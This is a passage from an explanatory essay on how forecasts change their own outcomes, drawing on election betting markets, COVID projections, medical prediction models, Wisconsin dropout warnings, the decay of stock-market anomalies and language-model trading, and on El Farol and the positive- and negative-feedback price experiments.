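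Two events from 2024 show how the index works. On the site Polymarket, the price of a bet on Donald Trump rose 11 cents on the dollar after his June debate with Joe Biden, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. After the July assassination attempt, the price also rose 11 cents, and it stayed there. The index is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt, so the second move should have influenced donors and the press much more.

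These scores are rough. Nechepurenko had no figures for how concentrated the trading was and assumed a moderate level throughout, but concentration can be high. In Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*, the top 1% of Polymarket accounts made 68% of the trading volume on races for Congress. Nechepurenko also judged the balance of buying and selling qualitatively. One-sided trading can be a sign of manipulation, which the index would then partly reward.

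More importantly, the index predicts influence without measuring it. Nechepurenko acknowledges that the argument requires an estimate of how much the outcome changes when the price changes, not just evidence that the price moved. The events of 2024 cannot supply this estimate. Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate to about 50% the next day, and he withdrew in July. But the debate alarmed both donors and traders, so the odds may have had no effect of their own.

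A false signal would make a better test because it is unrelated to the true state of the race. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) describes a 21-year-old man who published fabricated polls in 2026, but only to see how fast the figures would spread. The incident added to fears that bettors would try to move the odds, or even the outcome, for profit. Fortune (2026) reports that state and local election officials were discussing before the November midterms how to explain to the public that betting odds are not polls or vote counts.

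### Warnings in an epidemic

In an epidemic, a small reaction to a forecast can greatly change the number of cases because infections multiply. Suppose each case infects two people, so that one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If a warning persuades people to cut their contacts by 10%, each case infects 1.8 people and the tenth round has only 357 new cases. A 30% cut reduces that to 29. The forecast of 1,024 would then look far too high, even though it correctly described what would have happened without the warning.

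The best-known projection of the COVID-19 pandemic avoided this problem by stating its conditions. On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour. Governments did take measures and people did change their behaviour, so the lower death toll did not refute the estimate.

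It is much harder to tell how many contacts the projection itself prevented. The British government asked people to avoid non-essential contact on the day the report appeared and imposed a lockdown a week later. Meanwhile, people were watching hospitals in northern Italy run out of beds. Everyone received this news at about the same time, so there was no comparison group.

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson separated the effects of legal orders and voluntary caution by using phone records to compare visits to American businesses on either side of state and county borders where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and the orders accounted for only 7. Visits began to fall before the orders took effect and depended strongly on the number of deaths reported locally. People were therefore reacting to information about the disease, but the border comparison can't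 show how much they were reacting to projections, because people on both sides had heard the same projections.

### Accurate models that harm patients

In medicine, a forecast can have a large effect if doctors use it to decide who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that this effect can be harmful and that a routine accuracy check can miss the harm. Its main example is a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only those predicted to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

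A hypothetical example shows why the model still looks accurate. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and used to treat them all. Six months later, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second were alive. Trained on these results, the model predicts 70% and 50% survival. The centre now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 60%. The slow-growing group does as well as before, but without treatment only 30 of the fast-growing group survive, so the new policy has caused 20 more deaths.

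A common check is the AUC, which here is the share of pairs of one survivor and one patient who died that the model ranks correctly, counting ties as half. Before the change there were 120 survivors and 80 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranked 3,500 correctly and tied on 4,600, for an AUC of 0.60. Afterwards there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths. The model ranks 4,900 of the 10,000 pairs correctly and ties on 4,200, so its AUC rises to 0.70. The patients predicted to do badly now do even worse, which makes survivors easier to tell apart from patients who die.

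A calibration check would catch this problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survived. But it would also flag a model that saved lives, as in the sepsis example. If a model is well calibrated in every group both before and after doctors start using it, survival in each group can't have changed. The paper therefore calls such a model useless for decisions. This is a little too strong, since doctors might use the model to drop a treatment that doesn't prolong life and so spare patients the side effects.

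Either a rise or a fall in AUC can also be good news. For example, if doctors previously treated nobody and now give an effective drug to patients at high risk of a heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks and become harder to distinguish from the rest, so the AUC falls. To interpret the change, a hospital has to know whom it treated before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

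The proof covers a simple setting with two groups of patients, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one. In simulations the harmful pattern appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The simulations show that the harm could realistically happen, but not how often it does in hospitals. A trial that compared patients' outcomes with and without the model would measure the harm directly.

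### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. A high-risk label was meant to be self-defeating, since the school would see it and give the student more help.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system ranked students well. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and less than 70% of the high-risk group. These figures do not show how the labels affected graduation, because the groups differed before the students were labeled.

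The system added a margin of about 3 points to each student's estimated chance of graduating, and gave a high-risk label if the total was still below 78.5%. To measure the label's effect, Perdomo and colleagues compared students whose totals were within one point below this cut-off with students whose totals were within one point above it, 1,888 in all. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. The estimated effect of a moderate label instead of a low one was an increase of 2.2 points, and that interval also included zero.

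An effect of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the study can't rule out that the labels had no effect, and earlier randomised trials of similar systems were not encouraging. In one trial, with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, the schools that used a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year and no improvement on the other measures.

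The scores were also too pessimistic. Among White students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the typical predicted chance was about 35%. Successful help would make predictions look too low, but help that raised graduation rates by about 5 points cannot explain a 45-point gap unless it worked far better for students with very low scores than for those near the cut-off. Most of the error was probably in the model from the start.

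A weak effect would not be surprising, because nobody was required to act on the forecast. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk students first but, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), did not prescribe what they should do or systematically record what they did. Better predictions would not have solved this. Perdomo and colleagues found that information about a student's school and district identified the students who needed help about as effectively as individual scores did. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

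### Comparing the four fields

Effects can be compared directly only for elections and schooling. In the laboratory, a win probability 20 percentage points away from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, but field experiments with polls have produced conflicting evidence on whether turnout changes. Labeling students high-risk may have raised graduation rates by 4.8 percentage points, or not at all. For epidemics, nobody has separated the effect of published projections from that of other news. For medical care, the 20 deaths in the radiotherapy example are hypothetical.

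The medical effect could still be the largest for the individual, because the cancer centre uses the prediction to decide whether to treat, and a patient who isn't treated loses the whole benefit of treatment. A voter who reads a forecast is also influenced by habit and a sense of duty, and a Wisconsin counsellor who saw a high-risk label could do a great deal or nothing. Forecasters can often find out in advance how closely a decision will follow their forecast, even when they can't measure the response function.

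The size of the effect on individuals is also a poor guide to the error in the forecast. If the effect estimated in Wisconsin held for all students labelled high-risk, about 11% of the total, it would raise the state's graduation rate by only half a point, and a forecast of that rate could safely ignore it. But a half-point shift can change the winner of an election, and a 10% cut in contacts during an epidemic can remove two-thirds of the cases by the tenth round.

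## Why do profitable patterns in market prices disappear, and how completely?

Market forecasters often change the outcome by acting on their own forecasts, whereas in elections and medicine a forecast usually changes the outcome because someone else reads it and responds. A trader who expects a share to rise has a reason to buy it, and buying pushes the price up.

Suppose shares with some trait reliably gain 1% over the next month, and trading them costs 0.2%. A share priced at $100 today will be worth $101 in a month, so a buyer makes about 80 cents after costs. Traders who know the pattern keep buying until today's price reaches about $100.80. The remaining gain of about 0.2% only covers the cost of trading, so they stop there.

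The forecast that the share will be worth $101 still comes true, but the forecast of a 1% gain fails because most of the gain came early and went to whoever already owned the share. The return forecast that stays correct after traders act on it is 0.2%. Traders who find the pattern independently are enough to bid up the price, and a single trader with enough money could do it alone.

### Why some predictability has to remain

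The efficient market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect all available information. Crooked Timber's *Bookblogging* (2009) describes the reasoning that rational, well-informed traders would trade on any predictable pattern in prices until it was gone. Economists soon realised that the same argument covers other information, such as news about a company's future earnings.

Information costs money to find. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, pointed out that if prices reflected all available information, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so nobody would do any. Prices would then reflect no information, and research would become profitable again. Neither situation can last. The same problem arises with a beach that is crowded only when people expect it to be empty.

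In their model, a share's payoff has two parts. A trader can learn the first part by paying a research cost c, and nobody can learn the second. Informed traders, who have paid, buy more when the first part is high. This raises the price, so uninformed traders can infer something about the first part for free. They can't infer it exactly, because random changes in the supply of shares also move the price. As more traders pay for research, the others can infer more from the price, so research gives less of an advantage. The market settles when informed and uninformed traders are equally well off.

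At that point the price still does not reflect everything that research could reveal. The missing share of the variation is (e^(2ac) − 1)/n, where a measures how much traders dislike risk, c is the cost of research, and n is the variance of the knowable part of the payoff divided by the variance of the unknowable part. If n = 1 and ac = 0.05, the missing share is about 10.5%. Halving the cost of research cuts this to about 5.1%. The amount of random variation in supply does not appear in the formula. More of it makes the price less informative, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders do research, and the two effects cancel exactly. Grossman and Stiglitz proved this only for one kind of trader and for normally distributed payoffs, but the basic argument doesn't depend on those details.

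They called the result an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". In the example of the $100 share, if finding the pattern costs traders another 0.1% of what they invest, a gain of about 0.3% will remain instead of 0.2%. That gain is predictable, but it roughly equals the traders' costs.

Timmermann and Granger (2002) argue in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* that stable forecasting patterns are unlikely to last long, because they "self-destruct" once many investors find them. A model's track record is therefore hard to interpret. Ten good years show that the model worked while few people were using it, but not how many use it now. Tests of market efficiency have a similar problem, because they have to establish that a trader could have made the profit at the time. A researcher who runs a modern method on prices from the 1970s may find profits that nobody had the means to find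 then.

### Are markets "anti-inductive"?

Induction means expecting a pattern that has held so far to continue. In *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argued that markets work against induction because traders who notice a pattern trade on it, which makes it disappear.

The word is too strong if taken literally, because competition removes the profit from a known pattern without reversing the pattern. If past patterns reliably reversed, traders could profit from the reversal until it disappeared too.

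A commenter on Yudkowsky's post, behemoth, made the more important objection that events can stay predictable even when prices are not. Suppose the biased coin in the post's example has landed heads nine times in a row. A forecaster who started with no idea of the bias would give the next toss a 10 in 11 chance of heads, about 91%, and the coin will not change because people believe this. Traders would pay about 91 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the next toss is heads, so the buyer makes nothing on average even though the event is easy to forecast.

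Even the direction of a price can be predictable. Before the tenth toss, a contract on the eleventh also costs 90.9 cents. If the tenth toss is heads, its price rises to 91.7 cents, and if it is tails, the price falls to 83.3 cents. So the price will rise 10 times out of 11. But the fall is ten times as large as the rise, so the average change is zero.

A company's sales, like the coin, can stay predictable after everyone knows the pattern. If an ice-cream maker sells more every summer, its sales will still rise in July even though everyone expects it. The share price in April already allows for the rise, so knowing about it earns an investor nothing. The anti-inductive claim therefore applies to the return on a share, after allowing for risk and costs, and not to the company's business.

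Market beliefs do sometimes affect the events they are about, and another commenter gave mortgages as an example. If investors bet heavily that homeowners' defaults are unrelated, one bad loss can make companies cut jobs, and the people who lose those jobs have mortgages too. The defaults then become related, partly because investors relied on them being unrelated.

### What happened to 97 anomalies

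An anomaly is a measurable trait of shares that predicted their later returns in past data. One of the best known is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. Academic journals have described hundreds of anomalies, and any investor who reads one of the articles can learn how to trade on the pattern.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 such patterns from 80 studies of American shares. In most cases, they ranked the shares each month by the trait that the original study had linked to returns. They then bought the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the worst. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls. The return on such a long-short portfolio is the difference between the two groups' returns, so movements of the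 whole market largely cancel out.

The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month during the years the original researchers studied, 0.402% between the end of those years and publication (a gap of nearly five years on average), and 0.264% after publication. McLean and Pontiff compare each anomaly with its own record in the original study period, and estimate that returns were 26% lower before publication and 58% lower after it.

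McLean and Pontiff use the gap before publication to separate the effect of luck from the effect of publication. Researchers try many traits, and some will have matched past returns by chance. Those chance matches fail once new data arrive, whether or not the article has appeared. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that luck can explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the anomaly from the publication and traded on it. Luck probably explains less than 26%, since some traders read drafts before publication.

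Several other findings fit this account. After publication, trading in the affected shares increased, and short sellers concentrated more on shares the anomaly identified as overpriced. Each portfolio also began to move more closely with other published anomalies and less closely with unpublished ones, as it would if the same funds were now trading all the published anomalies. Less of the return remained when the shares were cheap to trade and had little company-specific risk. Those portfolios had tended to earn less even before publication, which suggests that some traders had already found the patterns.

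If the returns had been a reward for bearing risk, publication should not have changed them, because investors who learned that a risky group of shares earned more would still have required the extra return to hold those shares.

Cheaper trading could also explain the decline, and it is harder to rule out because trading costs fell over the same decades. McLean and Pontiff compared anomalies within the same month, so that anything affecting all of them equally would cancel out, and still found a 53% fall in returns after publication. For the first two years after publication, returns stayed at about the level they had reached just before it, and they dropped further only in the third. The estimates for single years are rough, but a slow decline is plausible if investors take time to read an article, test the idea and raise money.

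### Ratios that nobody had published

A good test of publication's effect would compare published anomalies with similar unpublished patterns. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, built such a comparison group. They formed about 29,000 ratios from 242 items, nearly all from company accounts, for example by dividing one item by another, or the change in one item by last year's value of another. For each of about 200 published anomalies, they selected the ratios that had produced an average return at least twice its standard error in the original study's years, which gave roughly 6,000 ratios per anomaly.

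In later data, the published anomalies kept 53% of their original return, and the mined ratios kept 51%. If publication were the main cause of the decline, the mined ratios should have kept much more of their return.

There are two ways to defend publication as a cause. Many of the mined ratios measure the same things as published anomalies, such as how fast a company invests or how many new shares it issues, so a fund trading on the articles would have moved the prices of many of the same shares. Traders may also have found patterns by searching company accounts themselves, in which case competition did remove the returns, but journals were only one of the places where traders could learn of a pattern.

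The same study gives good evidence that the returns weren't all luck. As a check, Chen and colleagues mined the letters in companies' ticker symbols, which should contain no information. They formed 3,160 portfolios by, for example, buying the stock of every company whose symbol starts with A and selling the stock of those whose symbol starts with B. Portfolios that had done well by chance earned about nothing afterwards. Portfolios based on accounting ratios kept half their return, so a large part of the original return must have been real.

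The timing of the decline is also evidence against luck. The 20 kinds of accounting change that predicted returns best in 1963–1980 did just as well, on average, in 1981–2004. If their early success had been luck, it would have ended in 1981. From 2005 to 2022 they earned only 40% as much as in the first period.

Returns on all anomalies seem to have fallen at once in the early 2000s, when the internet and computerised trading made it much cheaper to find patterns and act on them. Chen and colleagues scaled each anomaly's return to 100 over its original sample period and found that returns after 2004 were about 60 lower. Once they allowed for this drop, whether an anomaly's own sample had ended made almost no difference to its returns, except perhaps for anomalies that the original articles had explained as a reward for risk.

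This is hard to reconcile with McLean and Pontiff, who still found a large effect when they compared anomalies within the same month. But their data end in 2013, and Chen and colleagues' test with the 2004 break did not include publication dates. In a version with publication dates and no break, publication lowered returns by a further 21 points (standard error 12), which is weak evidence of an effect. Publication probably lowers returns, but by less than the 32 points that McLean and Pontiff attribute to it.

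Anomalies with a theoretical explanation showed no sign of lasting better either. The original articles explained 36 of the anomalies as rewards for risk, which ought to last. After the sample ended, the returns on those 36 fell by 71%, compared with 42% for the rest, though the difference is only marginally significant.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay* gives luck a larger role. It measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return in excess of a safe investment divided by how much the return varies. It reports that this ratio fell by 5 percentage points more for each later year of publication. Perhaps more money was chasing new anomalies, or researchers had used up the real ones and were publishing more flukes. Signs of overfitting, such as the number of steps needed to compute the trait, helped predict which anomalies would fade. Measures of how easily traders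 could exploit an anomaly added little to the prediction. Overfitting may explain much of why one anomaly fades more than another, even if it cannot explain why nearly all of them weakened after 2004.

### The same anomalies in other countries

*Anomalies across the globe* (Jacobs and Müller, 2018) compared returns on 241 anomalies before and after publication in 39 stock markets from 1980 to 2015. In the United States, returns fell by 62% after publication, or by 66% when larger companies counted for more. None of the other 38 markets showed a reliable fall. Investors in those markets could read the same research, which suggests that knowledge alone does not remove a pattern.

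The foreign returns are also a strong test of whether the original results were luck. Most of the original studies used American data, and a fluke in those data would not be expected to reappear in Japan. Yet in the years after those studies ended, the anomalies earned about two-thirds as much in the major foreign markets as they had originally earned in America. Jacobs and Müller conclude that most anomalies were real mispricing and that the American decline came mainly from traders exploiting it. This allows a smaller role for luck than McLean and Pontiff's figure of up to 26%.

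Jacobs and Müller suggest that the patterns survived abroad because barriers to investing across borders kept out the money that would have removed them. Some of their tests support this, showing a decline in major foreign markets among only the largest companies or the anomalies that had been most profitable. Even then, the American decline was usually bigger. The study cannot separate the effect of publication on that decline from the effect of cheaper trading, since the United States may have had more traders able to take advantage of both.

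### Larger shares after 2005

Investors may care less about why a pattern faded than about how much profit is left. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) examined about 200 published anomalies and split the results by period and company size. The larger companies are those that together make up 90% of the market's value. The table gives the median long-short return before trading costs, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a month.

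| | All shares | Larger shares only |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| After 2005 | 19 | 7 |

On a $10,000 position, the median anomaly used to earn $48 a month and now earns $7 in larger companies' shares. Before 2006, 99% of the anomalies made money across all shares. Since then, 67% have made money in larger companies' shares, but half would have done so by chance if none worked.

Trading costs could easily use up the $7. Chen and Welch note that a typical anomaly portfolio replaces about 40% of its holdings each month. Even if each trade costs only 0.25%, selling the old holdings and buying new ones would cost around 20 basis points a month. Shares in larger companies are cheaper to trade than this, but a gain of 7 basis points would cover very little trading cost.

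The best of 170 anomalies, which favours companies with high cash profits, earned 66 basis points a month among larger shares after 2005. Much of that is probably luck, because it is the highest of so many results, and Chen and Welch estimate how much. They divide each anomaly's average return by its standard error. If no anomaly had any real return, these ratios would still vary by chance, with a variance of about 1. The actual variance was 1.09. By their formula, about 8% of that variance (1 − 1/1.09) reflects real differences between anomalies, and the best anomaly's estimated return shrinks from 66 basis points a month to 6.

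That adjustment pulls every result towards zero. Pulling the results towards the group's average instead would leave the best anomaly with about 13 basis points, and neither choice is obviously correct. Either way, an investor in larger American companies has had little to gain since 2005 from trading on anomalies in the academic literature.

Chen and Welch can separate luck from real differences between anomalies, but they can't separate the effect of publication from that of cheaper trading, because both grew stronger over the same years and splitting the data at 2005 captures them together. The results also don't rule out other ways of predicting markets, since the study covers each anomaly by itself, traded as its discoverers described. Chen and Welch say that machine-learning combinations of anomalies seem to do better, but in earlier work they cite, trading costs reduced the gains from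 combining anomalies to 0–20 basis points a month after 2005.

The shape of a strategy's decline does not reveal its cause. Analysts often suspect crowding, meaning that too many funds hold the same positions and might all sell together, but changes in risk, costs or chance can produce the same decline. Finding out who caused it requires data on what the funds held. Lee (2025), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, tested a crowding measure that fits a smooth curve to a strategy's past decline and checks whether performance below the curve warns of a crash. For eight American strategies, adding the measure made crash forecasts slightly worse. Lee also shows how such a measure can mislead. In simulated returns that were completely random, a crash was 1.6 times as likely in months when performance over the past three years looked poor, but only because the three years included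 the crash month itself. There was no extra risk in the following month.

### Language models as traders

Traders began using language models to read financial news only recently, so researchers can follow this source of profit from near its start. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether individual news headlines were good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The headlines covered 4,123 American companies from October 2021 to May 2024, and all appeared after the model's training data ended, so that data could not have included the price movements that followed.

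On about 90% of days, the model's ratings matched the direction of the market's first reaction. Nobody could trade on that, because the price had already moved. But prices kept drifting the same way for another day or two, mainly for small companies and after bad news. Buying the shares with good news and selling short those with bad news earned 34 basis points a day before costs. Only firms with very low trading costs could have kept much of that return. Ratings from GPT-1 and GPT-2, much smaller models, did not help predict the drift.

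The profits shrank quickly. The strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors were adopting language models and removing the drift by trading on it, and call the evidence "suggestive". In an interview for i3-invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said that the basic version had probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

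The dates only partly fit this explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The largest drop, from 6.54 to 3.68, therefore came almost entirely before most investors could have used either. The first figure also covers a single quarter, which may have been a good one by chance. The later declines could well reflect adoption, but no one has yet matched them to data on who was using the models.

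Language models may also help to predict the market as a whole. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) uses ChatGPT to identify good news and, based on the result, moves money each month between shares and a safe investment. This gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, compared with 0.30 for the market. The evidence is weaker than Lopez-Lira and Tang's, which used only headlines from after the model's training data ended, because here the training data may describe the events the model is supposed to predict. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* responds, correctly, that the model was built to understand language and not to forecast returns, but a model trained on language can still learn that prices crashed in a certain month.

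Two studies published in 2026 avoided it by collecting predictions live over the same ten months, from April 2025 to January 2026. In Chen and Pu (2026), *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, a language model searched the web each night and scored each of about 1,000 large American companies from −5 to 5. A portfolio of the 20 highest-scoring shares gained about 50%, while the index of all 1,000 gained about 26%. After adjustment for standard sources of risk, the portfolio earned 18.4 basis points a day more than expected, and trading costs would have taken less than a tenth of that.

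This result is striking because the older anomalies now earn almost nothing in large, heavily traded shares. The model did not identify losers, since its lowest-rated shares did about as well as the market. Chen and Pu suggest that good news is usually clear, while companies and their supporters on social media work to obscure bad news. Lopez-Lira and Tang, by contrast, had found the most profit in small companies and bad news. The 2025 profits therefore probably came from something new, found by a more capable system that could search for its own information, rather than from the old headline pattern. The 20 shares may also have done well for nine months partly by luck. Their excess return was about two and a half times its standard error, which is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence against chance.

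The other study, *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), is less encouraging. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, working at Spain's securities regulator, had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity rate the 35 companies in the main Spanish index each month. They bought the five highest-rated and sold short the five lowest-rated. Simple questions that a casual investor might ask produced only weakly useful ratings. The chatbots relied on old or invented figures, misunderstood financial measures and carried errors from one step to the next. They could beat the market when a person corrected their work step by step, and official company filings also improved their forecasts.

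The success with human help should be treated with some caution because the corrections sometimes continued after the first trading day of the month, when the portfolio's return began to count. The supervisors restricted the models to earlier information, but they could have seen how prices were moving themselves, and even an honest supervisor might look harder for mistakes in a rating that was turning out badly. With only ten monthly portfolios of ten shares each, a few such cases could affect the result.

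These two studies are compatible, since they used different markets, instructions and trading intervals. Neither can show whether profits shrink as more people use the same method, because ten months is too short and neither measured how many people used it. A better test would fix a strategy in advance, follow it for several years and record how many traders adopt something similar.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheaper research makes prices reveal more information, so the profits should shrink as language models make research cheaper. But their model assumes that everyone who pays for research learns the same true fact. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, argues that prices may instead come to reflect whatever interpretation the dominant algorithms share. If most trading systems misread a company's accounts in the same way, their trades will build the mistake into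 the price. A trader whose model reads the accounts correctly could then profit, at least until others switch to the better model.

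## When do expectations cancel out, and when do they feed on each other?

How long a shared error can last depends largely on whether feedback is positive or negative. Feedback is positive in a market, where a mistake that most traders share can look correct for a while because their trades move the price towards it. It is negative when everyone in a town expects the local bar to be quiet, because they all go and find out that evening that they were wrong.

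### The El Farol bar

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide separately each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 come. They know only how many people came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays home if they expect more.

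As with the town and its beach, a forecasting rule that everyone uses can't be right, because everyone goes if it predicts fewer than 60 and nobody goes if it predicts more.

Arthur therefore simulated people who predicted attendance using different rules. One rule predicted the same number as last week, another the average of the last four weeks, and another the number from five weeks ago. Each person received a few of these rules at random and followed whichever had been most accurate so far.

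Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always converged on 60. People kept switching rules, but on average about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and about 60% predicted fewer. Regular cycles soon disappeared, much as profitable patterns do in share prices. If several people expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks earlier, they stayed at home and broke the cycle.

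Arthur attributes the average to lopsided expectations correcting themselves. Suppose 70 of the 100 people rely for some time on rules that predict a crowd. Only 30 go, so rules that predict about 30 become the most accurate, and people who switch to them start going again. This requires some variety in the rules, because if every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week.

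An outsider could therefore forecast the long-run average attendance without knowing anyone's rules, but not next week's attendance. An outsider who knew all the rules and the starting figures could forecast every week exactly, because nothing in the simulation is random once Arthur has handed out the rules. The outsider would have to keep that forecast private, because announcing it would give all 100 people the same expectation.

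In 1997 the physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem into the minority game. The article *Economics* describes its rules. An odd number of players, N, repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player remembers which side won in each of the last M rounds and has a few strategies, each a table that gives a choice for every possible history. There are 2^M possible histories, and the players' behaviour depends on the ratio 2^M/N.

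When 101 players remember the last three rounds, there are only 8 possible histories. Many players then have similar strategies and rush to the same side, so the winning minority is much smaller than it could be. When they remember ten rounds, there are 1,024 possible histories, and the players behave more as if they were tossing coins. *Minority Games With Applications to Distributed Decision Making and Control* (2016) explains that the swings in how many players choose each side are smallest at an intermediate, critical ratio of histories to players, and that near this ratio the players do better than coin-tossers.

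*Multiple Choice Minority Game* finds that below the critical ratio, where players are crowded, the remembered history gives their strategies no information about which side will win next. Some information remains above that ratio. Crowded players thus eliminate every pattern they can detect but still produce large swings.

### Two markets that differ only in sign

Arthur had to assume how people forecast. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, observed it in an experiment in Amsterdam, which they published in a journal in 2009. They divided 78 participants, mostly students, into 13 groups of six. For 50 rounds, each person forecast the next price of an imaginary good, and a computer calculated the price from the group's average forecast:

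price = 60 + b × (average forecast − 60) + a small random amount

For six groups b was −20/21 (about −0.95), and for the other seven it was +20/21 (about +0.95). Participants in the negative groups advised importers, who bring in more of a product when they expect a high price and so lower the price. Those in the positive groups advised traders, who buy more of an asset when they expect a high price and so raise it. Participants knew this, but did not know the equation and could not see one another's forecasts. An exact forecast earned half a euro, and one that missed by 7 or more earned nothing.

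In both markets, 60 is the only self-consistent forecast. Prices in the negative groups jumped around for a few rounds and then stayed close to 60, in most groups well before the tenth round. In the positive groups, people's forecasts agreed almost at once, but usually not on 60. Prices swung slowly around 60 or hovered above it, and in most groups the swings shrank only gradually.

The first few rounds show why. Suppose everyone starts by forecasting 50, and ignore the random amount. With negative feedback the price is 69.5, so everyone misses by 19.5 and earns nothing. If they all forecast 69.5 next, the price falls to 50.9 and they again earn nothing. People soon notice that their forecasts alternate between too low and too high, so they try something in between. If they had forecast 59.8 in the second round, halfway between their first forecast and the first price, the price would have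 been 60.2.

With positive feedback, if everyone forecasts 50, the price is 50.5. Everyone misses by half a euro and earns over 99% of the maximum, so nobody has much reason to change their forecast, even though the price is far below 60. In general, the group's average forecast misses the price by 1/21 of the forecast's distance from 60 under positive feedback and by 41/21 of that distance under negative feedback, an error 41 times as large.

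People in the positive market may also notice a trend. Suppose the first two prices are 50 and 52, and everyone adds the last change to the last price. They forecast 54, and the price is 54.3. The next three prices are 56.7, 59.2 and 61.6. The price passes 60 because everyone expects the rise to continue, and it reaches about 69 in round 12. It then turns because the equation always puts the price slightly closer to 60 than the average forecast is, and this gap grows as the price moves away from 60. No forecast in the whole swing misses by more than half a euro.

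With negative feedback, the same rule and the same two starting prices produce prices of 65.7, then 41.5, then 100.7. Anyone who follows trends in this market loses money at once and stops. The participants' forecasts fit this reasoning. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports that people in the positive-feedback groups expected on average about 0.67 of the last price change to continue, while people in the negative-feedback groups ignored trends.

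Heemeijer and colleagues also simulated each market using forecasting rules estimated from the other market's groups. With the positive groups' rules, price swings in the negative market grew without limit. With the negative groups' rules, the positive market settled faster than it did with its own, mainly because people in the negative groups had learned to expect a price near 60.

In *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, Hommes (2013) explains the results with a model in which people choose among four simple rules and shift towards whichever has been forecasting best. Trend-following does best under positive feedback, while a rule that adjusts gradually does best under negative feedback. The model reproduces the prices well, but this is partly by design, since its four rules resemble those that researchers had estimated from people's forecasts in such experiments.

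Hommes also quotes a condition that Muth attached to rational expectations in 1961, that differences between people's forecasts have little effect on the market as long as their errors are not strongly correlated. People who make the same error in the negative market lose money until they stop making it, but in the positive market they can all overvalue or all undervalue the asset and still earn nearly full pay.

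### How one extra round produces bubbles

In 2008 Hommes and colleagues published an experiment that used nearly the same equation for a positive-feedback market but produced enormous bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and results. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 a round and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value, the worth of its future dividends, was 3/0.05 = 60. Participants knew both figures and could have calculated this value. The computer rejected forecasts above 1,000, but participants learned of this limit only if they tried to exceed it.

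Five of the six groups produced a bubble, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three rounds in a row. The six groups' highest prices averaged about 790, or 13 times the fundamental value.

The main difference was that people had to forecast two rounds ahead, so a trend-follower adds the last change twice. If prices again start at 50 and 52, the next six are 56, 64, 80, 108, 160 and 253, compared with 54, 57, 59, 62, 64 and 66 when people forecast one round ahead. Heemeijer and colleagues, whose seven positive-feedback groups produced no such bubble, also attribute the difference to the extra round.

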